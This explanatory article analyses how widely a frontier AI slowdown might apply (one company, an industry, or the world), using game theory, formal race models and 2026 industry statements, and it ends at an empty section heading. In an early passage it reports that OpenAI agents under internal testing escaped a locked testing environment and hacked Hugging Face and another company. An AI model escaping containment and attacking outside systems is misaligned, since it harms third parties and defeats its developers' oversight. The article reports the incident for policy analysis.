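# How far an AI slowdown reaches: one company, a whole industry or the world

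## What the scope of a slowdown is and why it matters

Frontier AI is the most capable AI that exists at a given time. A small number of companies develop it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each company's speed gives the others a reason to go faster, a pattern called race dynamics. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier AI development, from a limit on its speed to a full stop. A pause is a slowdown in which development stops for a time. The scope of a slowdown is the set of companies and countries it binds. A company can slow down alone, a legislature can slow every company in its country, and governments can agree to slow down together. Unless a slowdown covers everyone, those outside it remain free to continue, and may overtake the companies that slowed or run into the danger those companies slowed down to avoid.

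To determine the scope of a proposed slowdown, one has to ask whom it binds, what it slows, and what holds the parties to it (a pledge, a contract, a law or a treaty).

The scope of a slowdown also depends on which activities it limits. AI companies train models, release them to customers and increasingly use them to do the research for the next ones, and a limit on one of these activities need not affect the others. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, said in September 2026 that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a dangerous model would keep it from customers who might misuse it, but would not have prevented the incident behind much of the 2026 debate, which involved agents that OpenAI was testing internally. In July 2026,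 those agents escaped a locked testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at least one other company, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

How firmly a slowdown holds depends on whether it rests on a pledge, a contract, a law or a treaty. A company can withdraw a pledge whenever it likes. A contract between companies is harder to leave, but rivals that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent an agreed pause, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes the same worry inside the companies. A law binds every company in the country, willing or not, while a treaty binds states, which must then bind their own companies.

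### Five levels of scope

| Level | Whom the slowdown binds | Who remains free to continue | Usual instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One company | Every rival, at home and abroad | Pledge |
| 2 | A group of companies | Companies outside the group | Joint pledge or contract |
| 3 | All companies in one country | Companies in every other country | Law |
| 4 | A group of countries | Companies in countries outside the group | Treaty, with a law in each country |
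| 5 | All countries able to build frontier AI | Nobody, unless a party cheats | Treaty, with a law in each country |

The levels do not nest perfectly. For instance, a group of companies can span several countries but leave out some companies that a national law would cover. A slowdown at level 1 or 3 is unilateral, meaning that one company or one country slows while its rivals remain free to continue. A common rule is a limit on pace that binds every company in the group concerned, whether that group is a national industry or the whole world.

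### The coordination problem

Game theory gives a simple explanation of why a company that thinks the AI race is dangerous might not stop. In the game, two developers, A and B, must each choose whether to stop or go on without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how good each outcome is for A in two versions of the game. It also applies to B with the roles swapped.

| A's choice | B's choice | Value to A in a prisoner's dilemma | Value to A in a stag hunt |
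|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | 3 | 3 |
| Goes on | Stops | 4 | 2 |
| Goes on | Goes on | 2 | 1 |
| Stops | Goes on | 0 | 0 |

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues against the view that a major power should race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. It presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma between two powers, A and B. If B stops, A gets a payoff of 4 by going on and 3 by stopping. If B goes on, A gets 2 by going on and 0 by stopping. A therefore does better by going on whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both go on and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both stopped. A promise to stop does not help here, because each side gains by breaking it.

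In a stag hunt, each side does best to stop if the other stops. The name comes from a story in which two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. With the numbers in the last column, A prefers 3 to 2 if B stops and 1 to 0 if B goes on, so A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. Let *p* be the probability that B stops. Stopping is then worth 3*p* to A, and going on is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Stopping is the better choice for A if *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, going on is worth 2*p* + 2, which is more than 3*p* however likely B is to stop.

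Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum move from the first game towards the second in steps. The steps show that the disagreement is less about how dangerous the race is than about how much a developer would gain by being the only one left in it. They first cut the value of both continuing from 2 to 1, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely and leaves less time for safety research. That alone doesn't change the choice, since 1 is still better than 0. Then they cut the value of continuing alone from 4 to 3, arguing that winning may not bring lasting dominance if rivals can steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres. Now A is indifferent when B stops, so continuing is no longer better whatever B does. After discussing what cooperation can add, they end by ranking stopping together first, which makes the game a stag hunt. The last column of the table keeps this final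 ordering, but its numbers are only an illustration.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise an exception in a footnote and then set it aside. Human extinction may be worse than defeat by a rival. A developer that believed this, and believed that its own racing added much to the danger, could prefer stopping alone to both developers continuing. In a stag hunt with that preference, it would stop whatever the other did, without needing an agreement.

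The two games call for different remedies. In a stag hunt the parties need assurance, so public commitments help, as does verification (checks that show each party whether the others are complying). In a prisoner's dilemma the payoffs themselves have to change, for example through a penalty that an authority imposes on whoever goes on. In the table's prisoner's dilemma, a penalty between 1 and 2 produces a stag hunt, because going on alone is then worth less than 3 while stopping alone is still the worst outcome. A penalty above 2 makes stopping best whatever the other does. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty must be twice as large to have the same effect, so enforcement depends on verification too. These amounts are only illustrative, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to attend only to the ordering.

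Axios called the AI companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, since none could risk slowing down alone. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic scenarios for testing AI models, classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. These classifications are judgements about what the players want, not measurements. The same company could easily be in a stag hunt over safety testing, where it would gladly do what its rivals do, and in a prisoner's dilemma over the speed of training.

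### What changes as the scope widens

Each step up the levels leaves fewer rivals free to continue. A company that slows down alone has to worry about all of them, while a national law also binds its domestic rivals and a treaty can bind the foreign ones. How much this helps depends on how close the newly bound companies are to the frontier. Binding a developer that is years behind does little to reassure the leaders. *America First*, by the newsletter writer mtslive, uses this point to question whether a slowdown needs to be global. According to mtslive, the case for global coordination assumes that China would otherwise overtake the United States, but only one country can produce a frontier model. If that is right, level 3 would deliver most of what level 5 promises, at least until a foreign developer caught up.

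Widening a slowdown also means that more parties must agree and submit to checks, and that fewer are left to compete. Agreement gets harder quickly. Suppose a company in a stag hunt will stop only if it sees at least an even chance that all the others will stop, and it gives each of them, independently, a 90 per cent chance of stopping. The chance that all the others stop is 53 per cent if there are six of them, so the company joins, but 48 per cent if there are seven, so it stays out. Losing competition also does harm, because companies can compete to be careful. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. A rule that gave every company the same pace and precautions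 would leave them less to gain from being more careful than their rivals. It would also leave nobody outside the rule whose experience could show that it was badly designed.

### How the demand changed between 2023 and 2026

The best-known early call for a slowdown sought the widest scope. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March that gathered more than 31,000 signatures, called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter covered only training. It asked the laboratories to agree to a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. It did not explain how one laboratory would know that the others had stopped, and no general pause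 followed.

Amodei has since given a different reason for thinking a pause made little sense in 2023. He wrote that models were then too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra months. This objection is about timing, so it would apply whether the pause covered one company, the whole industry or the world.

Later proposals focused more on how a pause would work. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers pause together when tests find dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 per cent of whom thought that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In June 2026, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, as Felstead reported, and OpenAI joined Anthropic in calling for an international AI watchdog, according to Gizmodo.

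On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later 1,386, according to the reference list of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement describes a coordination problem in which every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

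The open letter from AI company employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet, though some of the coverage suggested it did. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this restraint made the statement work, because people could sign it without agreeing on whether the time to intervene had come. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. That would help if the companies are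 in a stag hunt, where players lack common knowledge. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, a thousand signatures change very little until the tools for coordination include a penalty.

By September OpenAI had paused some of its own training, and Amodei went further than the statement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI was contributing more and more to building its own successors, and a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. An extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, if researchers spent it on alignment (making models act as their developers intend), could in his view greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps of widening reach, not necessarily in strict order:

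1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and alone.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

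The step Anthropic took alone is at level 1. It lets outsiders see what the company is doing but does not itself slow anything. Limits on speed begin with the second step, which falls between levels 2 and 4 because it covers companies in several countries but depends on their governments. The third step moves towards level 5. Amodei was therefore offering to have Anthropic checked even if no other company was, but to slow down only if others did too.

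The other chief executives answered within days. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, that Musk wrote "Dario is right", and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the right path but details remained to be worked out. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Altman's promise to admit evaluators was the only concrete one, and that step does not slow a company down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that an unregulated race was a recipe for the worst outcomes, but asked whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that Amodei was winning the race he proposed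 to slow.

In his second essay, in November, Amodei called a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he repeated that developers had to slow down. He also outlined principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help. An American law based on these principles would bind Anthropic's domestic rivals whether or not they had agreed with him in September. It would not bind Chinese developers, for whom he proposed talks on AI safety alongside continued export controls.

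## Estimating how hard rival companies push one another

Amodei's speed limits make sense only if companies go faster than they would if they decided together. The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt assume this, because whoever writes the table picks the payoffs. Researchers use formal models of the race to try to derive the payoffs from what each company stands to win and lose. They can then ask how much slower companies would go under a common rule than in a race, and what changes when another company joins.

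### A race to skimp on precautions

The formal argument began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions), rather than a speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

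Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and all choose the same safety level *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra ε risk of disaster. Gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*); if this formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and cause a disaster 50 per cent of the time, while five teams choose one fifth and cause one 80 per cent of the time. Halving the enmity *e* between the two teams would lead them to take full precautions.

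Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes this race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, their formulas give no risk when neither team knows any capabilities, 33 per cent when each knows only its own, and 42 per cent when both know each other's as well. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. This result counts against the transparency that most proposals for a slowdown demand. However, the main purpose of transparency is to let teams respond to what they see others do, and the teams in the model cannot do this because they choose only once.

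### The hurdle for a month of delay

Estimating how many months a common rule would add requires a model that includes speed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models competing companies during a takeoff period, which starts when an AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when an AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its own compute (chips, data centres and electricity) between customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent. The company chooses the share for capability research and keeps it constant throughout the period.

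A larger share ends the takeoff period sooner but leaves less time to learn about safety. With Gan's numbers, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. Going slower also adds risk, because the company spends more months running models that might fail. Delay reduces the overall risk only if the extra safety research removes more risk than those extra months add.

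Two forces make each company go faster than the companies would choose as a group. One is a commercial prize, which a company is more likely to win if it arrives early. The other is that a catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them have built, but each company counts only its own loss when deciding how fast to go. Gan combines the two in a hurdle, the reduction in danger a company would need in order to accept one more month of delay.

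| Symbol | Meaning | Gan's value |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of companies | 3 |
| *r* | Monthly discount rate: how much less a reward is worth if it comes a month later | 0.25% |
| κ | Strength of the contest: each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by *e*^κ, where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718 | 0.075 |
| π | The prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain at the end | 0.5 |
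| *V* | Value of a month: how much the cumulative hazard falls if all the companies take a month longer | Depends on the pace |

The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the sum of the monthly risks over the takeoff period. The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), so a probability of 75 per cent corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39. If *V* is 1 per cent, a month of delay lowers *H* by 0.01.

Take a company that considers waiting a month while its rivals carry on. The cumulative hazard falls by only *V*/*N*, since the rivals' models are as dangerous as before. Waiting costs the company *r*, because its reward comes later. It also costs κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, because the company becomes less likely to win the prize. The company therefore waits only if *V*/*N* is at least *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the hurdle for a racing company:

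*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Under a common rule, all the companies wait together, so the hazard falls by the full *V* and no company loses ground to a rival. The only downside is that the rewards come later, so waiting is worthwhile whenever *V* ≥ *r*.

For three companies, the racing hurdle is 3 × 0.25 per cent plus 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, which is 0.75 per cent plus 7.5 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent a month. That is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule, which is 0.25 per cent. Most of the difference comes from the prize. A month's delay lowers a company's chance of winning it by about 1.7 percentage points, a loss of 2.5 per cent of everything the company expects to gain. Since the company gets only a third of the safety benefit of a joint delay, that benefit has to be three times as large as the loss, or 7.5 per cent, to make up for it.

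In this model companies keep speeding up until the value of a month reaches their hurdle. Gan calculates where that happens for different numbers of companies and for a common rule:

| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
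| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A research share of 0.06 per cent is close to a pause at first but becomes less so over time, because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. By month 69 a company would have nearly 3,000 times as much compute as at the start, so 0.06 per cent of it would be more than the company's original stock. The 69-month figure therefore depends on companies continuing to build data centres at full speed during the slowdown.

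The common rule in the table is also the pace that would maximize the companies' combined profit. Gan leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else and the benefit customers would get from better models. A government that counted both could want a slower or faster pace.

The last row matters for the choice of scope because Gan's model has no foreign companies, and a country with rivals close behind might not be able to wait 69 months. If the rule can delay arrival by only a year, the probability of catastrophe falls by 28 percentage points instead of 69.

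Gan also separates the effects of the two forces. If the prize went to a random company regardless of speed, three companies would use 0.33 per cent of their compute for capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 12 per cent. If each company still competed for the prize but counted all the danger it added, the figures would be 3.1 per cent and 33 per cent. Either change alone would slow the race a great deal because the forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger acts as if every reward for speed were three times as large. Removing the competition for the prize therefore closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but only 39 per cent if it is done second. A common rule achieves much more than one company's restraint because it removes both forces at once.

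### More companies, or fewer

Gan's racing hurdle is 5.0 per cent a month for two companies, 8.3 per cent for three and 10.6 per cent for four. Each new company reduces the others' share of the benefit from waiting and gives them one more rival to win the prize from. At four companies the model reaches its limit, with everything except the 5 per cent for safety going into capability research and nothing left for customers. No real company could survive this way, but the model allows it because Gan leaves customer revenue out of the companies' goals.

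Gan also assumes that, for a given research share, the industry's total danger is the same however many companies there are. If each company instead brought its own fixed amount of danger, research shares could fall as companies joined. In the cases Gan calculated, total risk still rose as the number of companies grew from one to five.

In Gan's model, a new company brings its own compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead holds the industry's resources fixed and has firms divide them between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms still shifts them towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely once artificial general intelligence arrives. The two models agree on the direction of the effect despite their different assumptions about resources, which is reassuring, but both include a large reward for being first.

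Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some chief executives warn about AI while building it as fast as they can. Bueno de Mesquita added that firms may support industry-wide rules because shared constraints relieve the pressure on them. Amodei's call for a joint slowdown would then be consistent with Anthropic's commercial interest, though it may still be a good idea.

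In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but it makes the outcome safer if the industry is below the critical size and more dangerous if it is above. Limiting compute could therefore make the outcome more dangerous in an industry with only a few firms, because they might cut safety research along with everything else. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, the model also supports a public project that puts safety before speed, since private firms would respond by being more careful.

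More competition can sometimes reduce danger. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this can happen when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Competition can also slow companies down. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a firm may delay releasing its AI to learn from its rivals' experiments. They also find that firms seeking a first-mover advantage can release too early, and that this is more likely when their technologies are more closely related. Their model is about release, so it is of little use for estimating how fast companies would train models internally.

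With Gan's numbers, going from three racing companies to two lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53 per cent, while a common rule for all three lowers it to 6 per cent. Mergers are a poor substitute for a rule if the remaining companies are still racing.

### Publishing everything at once

Gan finds one other arrangement that slows companies to the pace of a common rule, without a speed limit. Every company would have to publish its capability findings immediately and in full. All of them would then work from the same frontier, so no company could get ahead and speed would no longer help anyone win the prize.

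Publishing findings would also correct how each company weighs the danger. In a race, a company that speeds up gets all the benefit of arriving earlier, while others bear part of the risk. If findings are shared, its extra research makes everyone arrive slightly earlier and raises everyone's danger in the same proportion. The company then faces the same trade-off as the whole industry, and the hurdle falls to *r*. In Gan's calculation, average research drops to 0.06 per cent of compute, the same as under a common rule.

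This is surprising, because open publication is usually thought to speed technology up. The result depends on companies publishing everything immediately. If they published after a delay, they would keep a head start for that long, and part of the contest would return. They would also have a reason to keep their best research out of what they published. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read everything. Publication would have to cover many companies, since a company that published alone would give its findings to its rivals and get nothing back. The result is best understood as an explanation of what drives the race. As a policy, it would require auditors to check that no company withheld anything, which may be no easier than checking a speed limit.

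### Where the numbers come from

Gan's model takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent for three racing companies as inputs. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for American regulation published in August 2026. The paper describes how independent assessors might estimate each company's risk and uses these figures, "for the sake of example", as the assessors' estimates for an industry of three companies. It describes both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment as highly uncertain.

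In the same example, the AI Futures Project supposed that a system of risk limits could bring the probability of catastrophe down to about 40 per cent. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period would lower it to the same level, and uses this to calculate how fast safety research must reduce the danger. Gan's results depend heavily on that rate. If safety research taught companies nothing, delay would only prolong their exposure to the danger, and they would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

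Gan also sets the strength of the contest, κ, by assumption rather than measurement, choosing it so that racing companies in the model spend half of their compute on capability research. At that pace the value of a month is 8.3 per cent, of which discounting and the shared danger account for only 0.75 per cent. The rest must come from the prize, the only other source in the model. The assumed pace determines only the product of κ and π, not either value alone. If κ stays the same but the prize makes up a quarter of the companies' total gains instead of half, three racing companies use about 8 per cent of their compute for research, and the probability of catastrophe is 49 per cent instead of 75.

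Gan tests several of these choices. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The racing hurdle is then 1.7 per cent a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule instead of 33 times. If the full-speed probability is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ makes the companies race at the assumed pace, because the other forces alone make them race faster. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives a probability of 5 to 10 per cent, which is below that threshold. But those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than the full-speed probability used in the model.

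The length of the takeoff period causes a similar problem. When it is shorter than about 13 months, Gan cannot find a κ that fits the assumed pace. If κ keeps its original value, companies race as fast as the model allows when the takeoff lasts 9 months. When it lasts 36 months, they use 33 per cent of their compute for research, and the probability of catastrophe is 66 per cent. A rule common to all the companies brings that probability below 10 per cent in both cases.

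So the numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates for real companies, and nobody should tell a legislature that a common rule would gain 51 months. The direction of the effect is more robust than its size. As long as faster research makes an extra month more valuable, a racing company's hurdle is higher than the common one for any positive *r*, κ and π.

### When companies can answer each other

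In Gan's model, companies choose a pace once and never revise it, although real companies watch each other closely. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, and can see how far the other has got. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g*, below the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster can happen only when the more capable firm has gone beyond what safety knowledge can handle, and it would end both firms' profits for good.

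Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In racing, both firms go at top speed forever. In pacing, a leader that is not too far beyond the threshold waits for the other firm to catch up, and the two then advance together as fast as safety knowledge grows. Which pattern can last depends on how the hazard compares with the profits from going faster. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress at top speed raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The last column of the table uses illustrative values, with α at 20 per cent a year, β at 10 per cent and *g* at one half.

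| Hazard beyond the threshold | Which pattern can last | In the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 5% a year |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 5% to 10% a year |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Only pacing | Above 10% a year |

The cutoffs are easiest to understand if the hazard is constant beyond the threshold. Two equal firms that pace instead of racing give up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β), and if the hazard is lower than that, both prefer to race. Either firm can also secure at least the racing payoff by going at top speed whatever the other does, so no promise or threat can make lasting pacing worthwhile. Both firms get what they want, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma, but they count only their own profits. In the illustration they would race at a hazard of 4 per cent a year, which hardly anyone outside the firms would accept. A government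 would then have to bring about any slowdown.

Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something like a stag hunt. Both would rather slow down together, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up its lead for a short period of safety. The threat that any defection would start a permanent race can keep both firms at the slower pace, so they could hold to it without a law if each expected the other to do the same.

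Above the upper cutoff, a leader would slow down for a while even if its rival always raced, because the profit growth it would give up, (1 − *g*)α, is less than the hazard it would avoid. Racing at top speed then cannot last. This is close to the exception in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's footnote, where a developer fears the race so much that it would rather stop alone. But if capabilities are already far beyond what safety knowledge can handle, the leader keeps racing even above the cutoff, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. A slowdown that begins late may therefore fail where an earlier one would have held.

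High danger cannot end the race in this way in Gan's model, mainly because every company adds to the danger, so one that waits still faces the danger from the others. Fudenberg and Koh assume that danger comes only from the most capable AI model, so a leader that drops back to the threshold removes all of it until the rival catches up. Gan's racing hurdle of 8.3 per cent also contains no term for the level of danger. If κ stayed the same, greater danger would raise the value of a month and slow the companies down, but they would still go faster than under a common rule. When Gan recalculates the model for a different level of danger, κ changes too, so three companies still race at 50 per cent by construction.

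The disagreement is partly about what "racing" means. Fudenberg and Koh use the word to mean top speed, while Gan uses it to mean whatever pace the companies choose separately. The rest of the disagreement depends on whether a company a few months behind the leader is nearly as dangerous as the leader. If it is, a leader's restraint removes little of the danger, which strengthens the case for binding every frontier company.

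Faster safety research makes pacing easier. In the illustration, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 2 and 4 per cent a year, so firms would pace at hazards that previously led to a race. But even very fast safety progress does not rule out racing if the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily as capabilities move further beyond the threshold. Greater patience can also help, because patient firms give more weight to dangers late in a race.

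In the two-firm model, information about rivals has the opposite effect to the one Armstrong and colleagues found. When firms can respond to each other, seeing a rival's progress lets them punish a breach, so hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. This favours transparency between companies that can still change course. But nobody has measured α, β or the hazard for any real pair of companies, so the model cannot show whether OpenAI and Anthropic could hold each other to a slower pace or would need a law.

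## Deciding whether one company should slow down alone

A company that thinks its models are becoming dangerous may have to act before there is any law or agreement on pace. Whether it should slow down alone depends on four estimates:

1. how much danger it would remove from its own models
2. whether its rivals would speed up or slow down in response
3. how much revenue and how many staff it would lose
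4. whether it would still be near the frontier when its caution mattered most

Nobody has measured any of these for a real company. Gan's model gives illustrative figures for the first two, and the pauses of 2026 give some idea of what a company loses in a short slowdown.

### What one company's restraint achieves

In Gan's baseline, three racing companies each put half of their compute into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Gan then limits one company to a smaller share while the other two choose the pace that suits them best, and compares the outcome with that of a rule limiting all three to the smaller share.

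| Restrained company's research share | Share its rivals then choose | Probability of catastrophe if one company slows | Probability if all three slow | Part of the common rule's benefit that one company achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

Most of the benefit comes from the company's own restraint, because each company causes a third of the danger in this model. If one company cut its research share to 0.06 per cent and its rivals changed nothing, the probability of catastrophe would fall to about 61 per cent. The rivals also slow down, which lowers it further to 57 per cent. The probability stays that high because two companies that keep racing can easily cause a catastrophe on their own.

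Gan does not report what the restrained company loses, but the formulas allow a rough calculation. A company that used 10 per cent of its compute for research would finish about ten months after its rivals, and its chance of winning the commercial prize would fall from 33 per cent to about 19 per cent. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe would rise from 25 to 32 per cent. On balance, the company would expect to be only 1 or 2 per cent worse off. If it used 0.06 per cent of its compute for research, it would finish about four years after its rivals, almost certainly lose the prize and expect to be about a fifth worse off.

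In this scenario, a company therefore gives up much less with a moderate slowdown than with a near-stop. But the calculation leaves out income from customers during the takeoff period, and a company that expected a much lower risk of catastrophe would get less in return for the prize it gave up. The company might also abandon a very strict pledge, because at 0.06 per cent another month of delay removes far less danger than the racing hurdle requires, and the company would gain by speeding up again.

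### Whether rivals would slow down too

In Gan's model, when one company slows down, its rivals may either speed up or slow down, because its restraint raises each rival's chance of winning the prize. As a rival's chance gets closer to even, a further head start adds more to it, which is a reason to speed up. But a rival that is more likely to win also has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down.

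Let Π be the value of the prize, *B* what each company keeps whether or not it wins, and *p* a rival's chance of winning. One more month of head start is then worth κ × Π*p*(1 − *p*)/(*B* + Π*p*) to the rival, as a fraction of everything it expects to gain. This fraction gets smaller as *p* rises if Π*p*² is greater than *B*(1 − 2*p*). With *N* equal companies, *p* is 1/*N*, and the condition becomes:

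Π/*B* > *N*(*N* − 2)

A small slowdown by one company leads the others to slow down as well if Π/*B* is above *N*(*N* − 2), and to speed up if it is below.

With two companies the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three companies, the rival slows down only if the prize is worth more than three times *B*. This threshold rises to eight times *B* with four companies and fifteen times with five. As a share of everything the industry stands to gain, the prize must be more than half with three companies, two thirds with four and three quarters with five. Restraint is therefore more likely to spread in an industry with few companies and a very large prize.

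Gan's baseline has three companies and a prize of exactly three times *B*, so a very small slowdown by one company would leave its rivals' pace unchanged. The larger slowdowns in the table make the rivals slow down too. Because Gan assumed the size of the prize, a board cannot use the model to predict whether its own rivals would speed up or slow down. But even if both rivals responded by going to the model's limit of 95 per cent, one company's drop to 0.06 per cent would still lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 68.

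### Staying near the frontier

The timing of a slowdown matters because the danger varies during the takeoff. Gan assumes that three quarters of it falls in the second half of the rise in capability, which takes only the last three months of an 18-month takeoff. A company that used up its lead on an early slowdown could have little influence over the most capable models during those months.

However, a pause can delay a company by less than the pause's length if the company keeps adding compute. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's baseline, a company that did no capability research for the first year and then returned to using half of its compute for it would finish after about 23 months instead of 18. It would finish about five months later, having done a year of extra safety research.

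The effect on customers depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a company that first puts all its compute into safety research and then repeats the development path it would otherwise have followed, with limits on both the monthly danger and the delay. If safety research is as productive as the baseline assumes, the version of this plan with the smallest loss to customers starts with 7.5 months of safety research. Customers then lose 4.1 per cent of the value they would have received from the company's services over five years. Under a more cautious version, which puts all spare compute into safety throughout, they lose 13 per cent over five years and everything over the first two. Few companies could survive two years without serving customers, so the cautious version is hardly a realistic option for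 a company acting alone.

Staff losses are harder to estimate. Researchers who want to build the most capable models might leave for a rival, although others might prefer a careful employer.

### Investors and computing contracts

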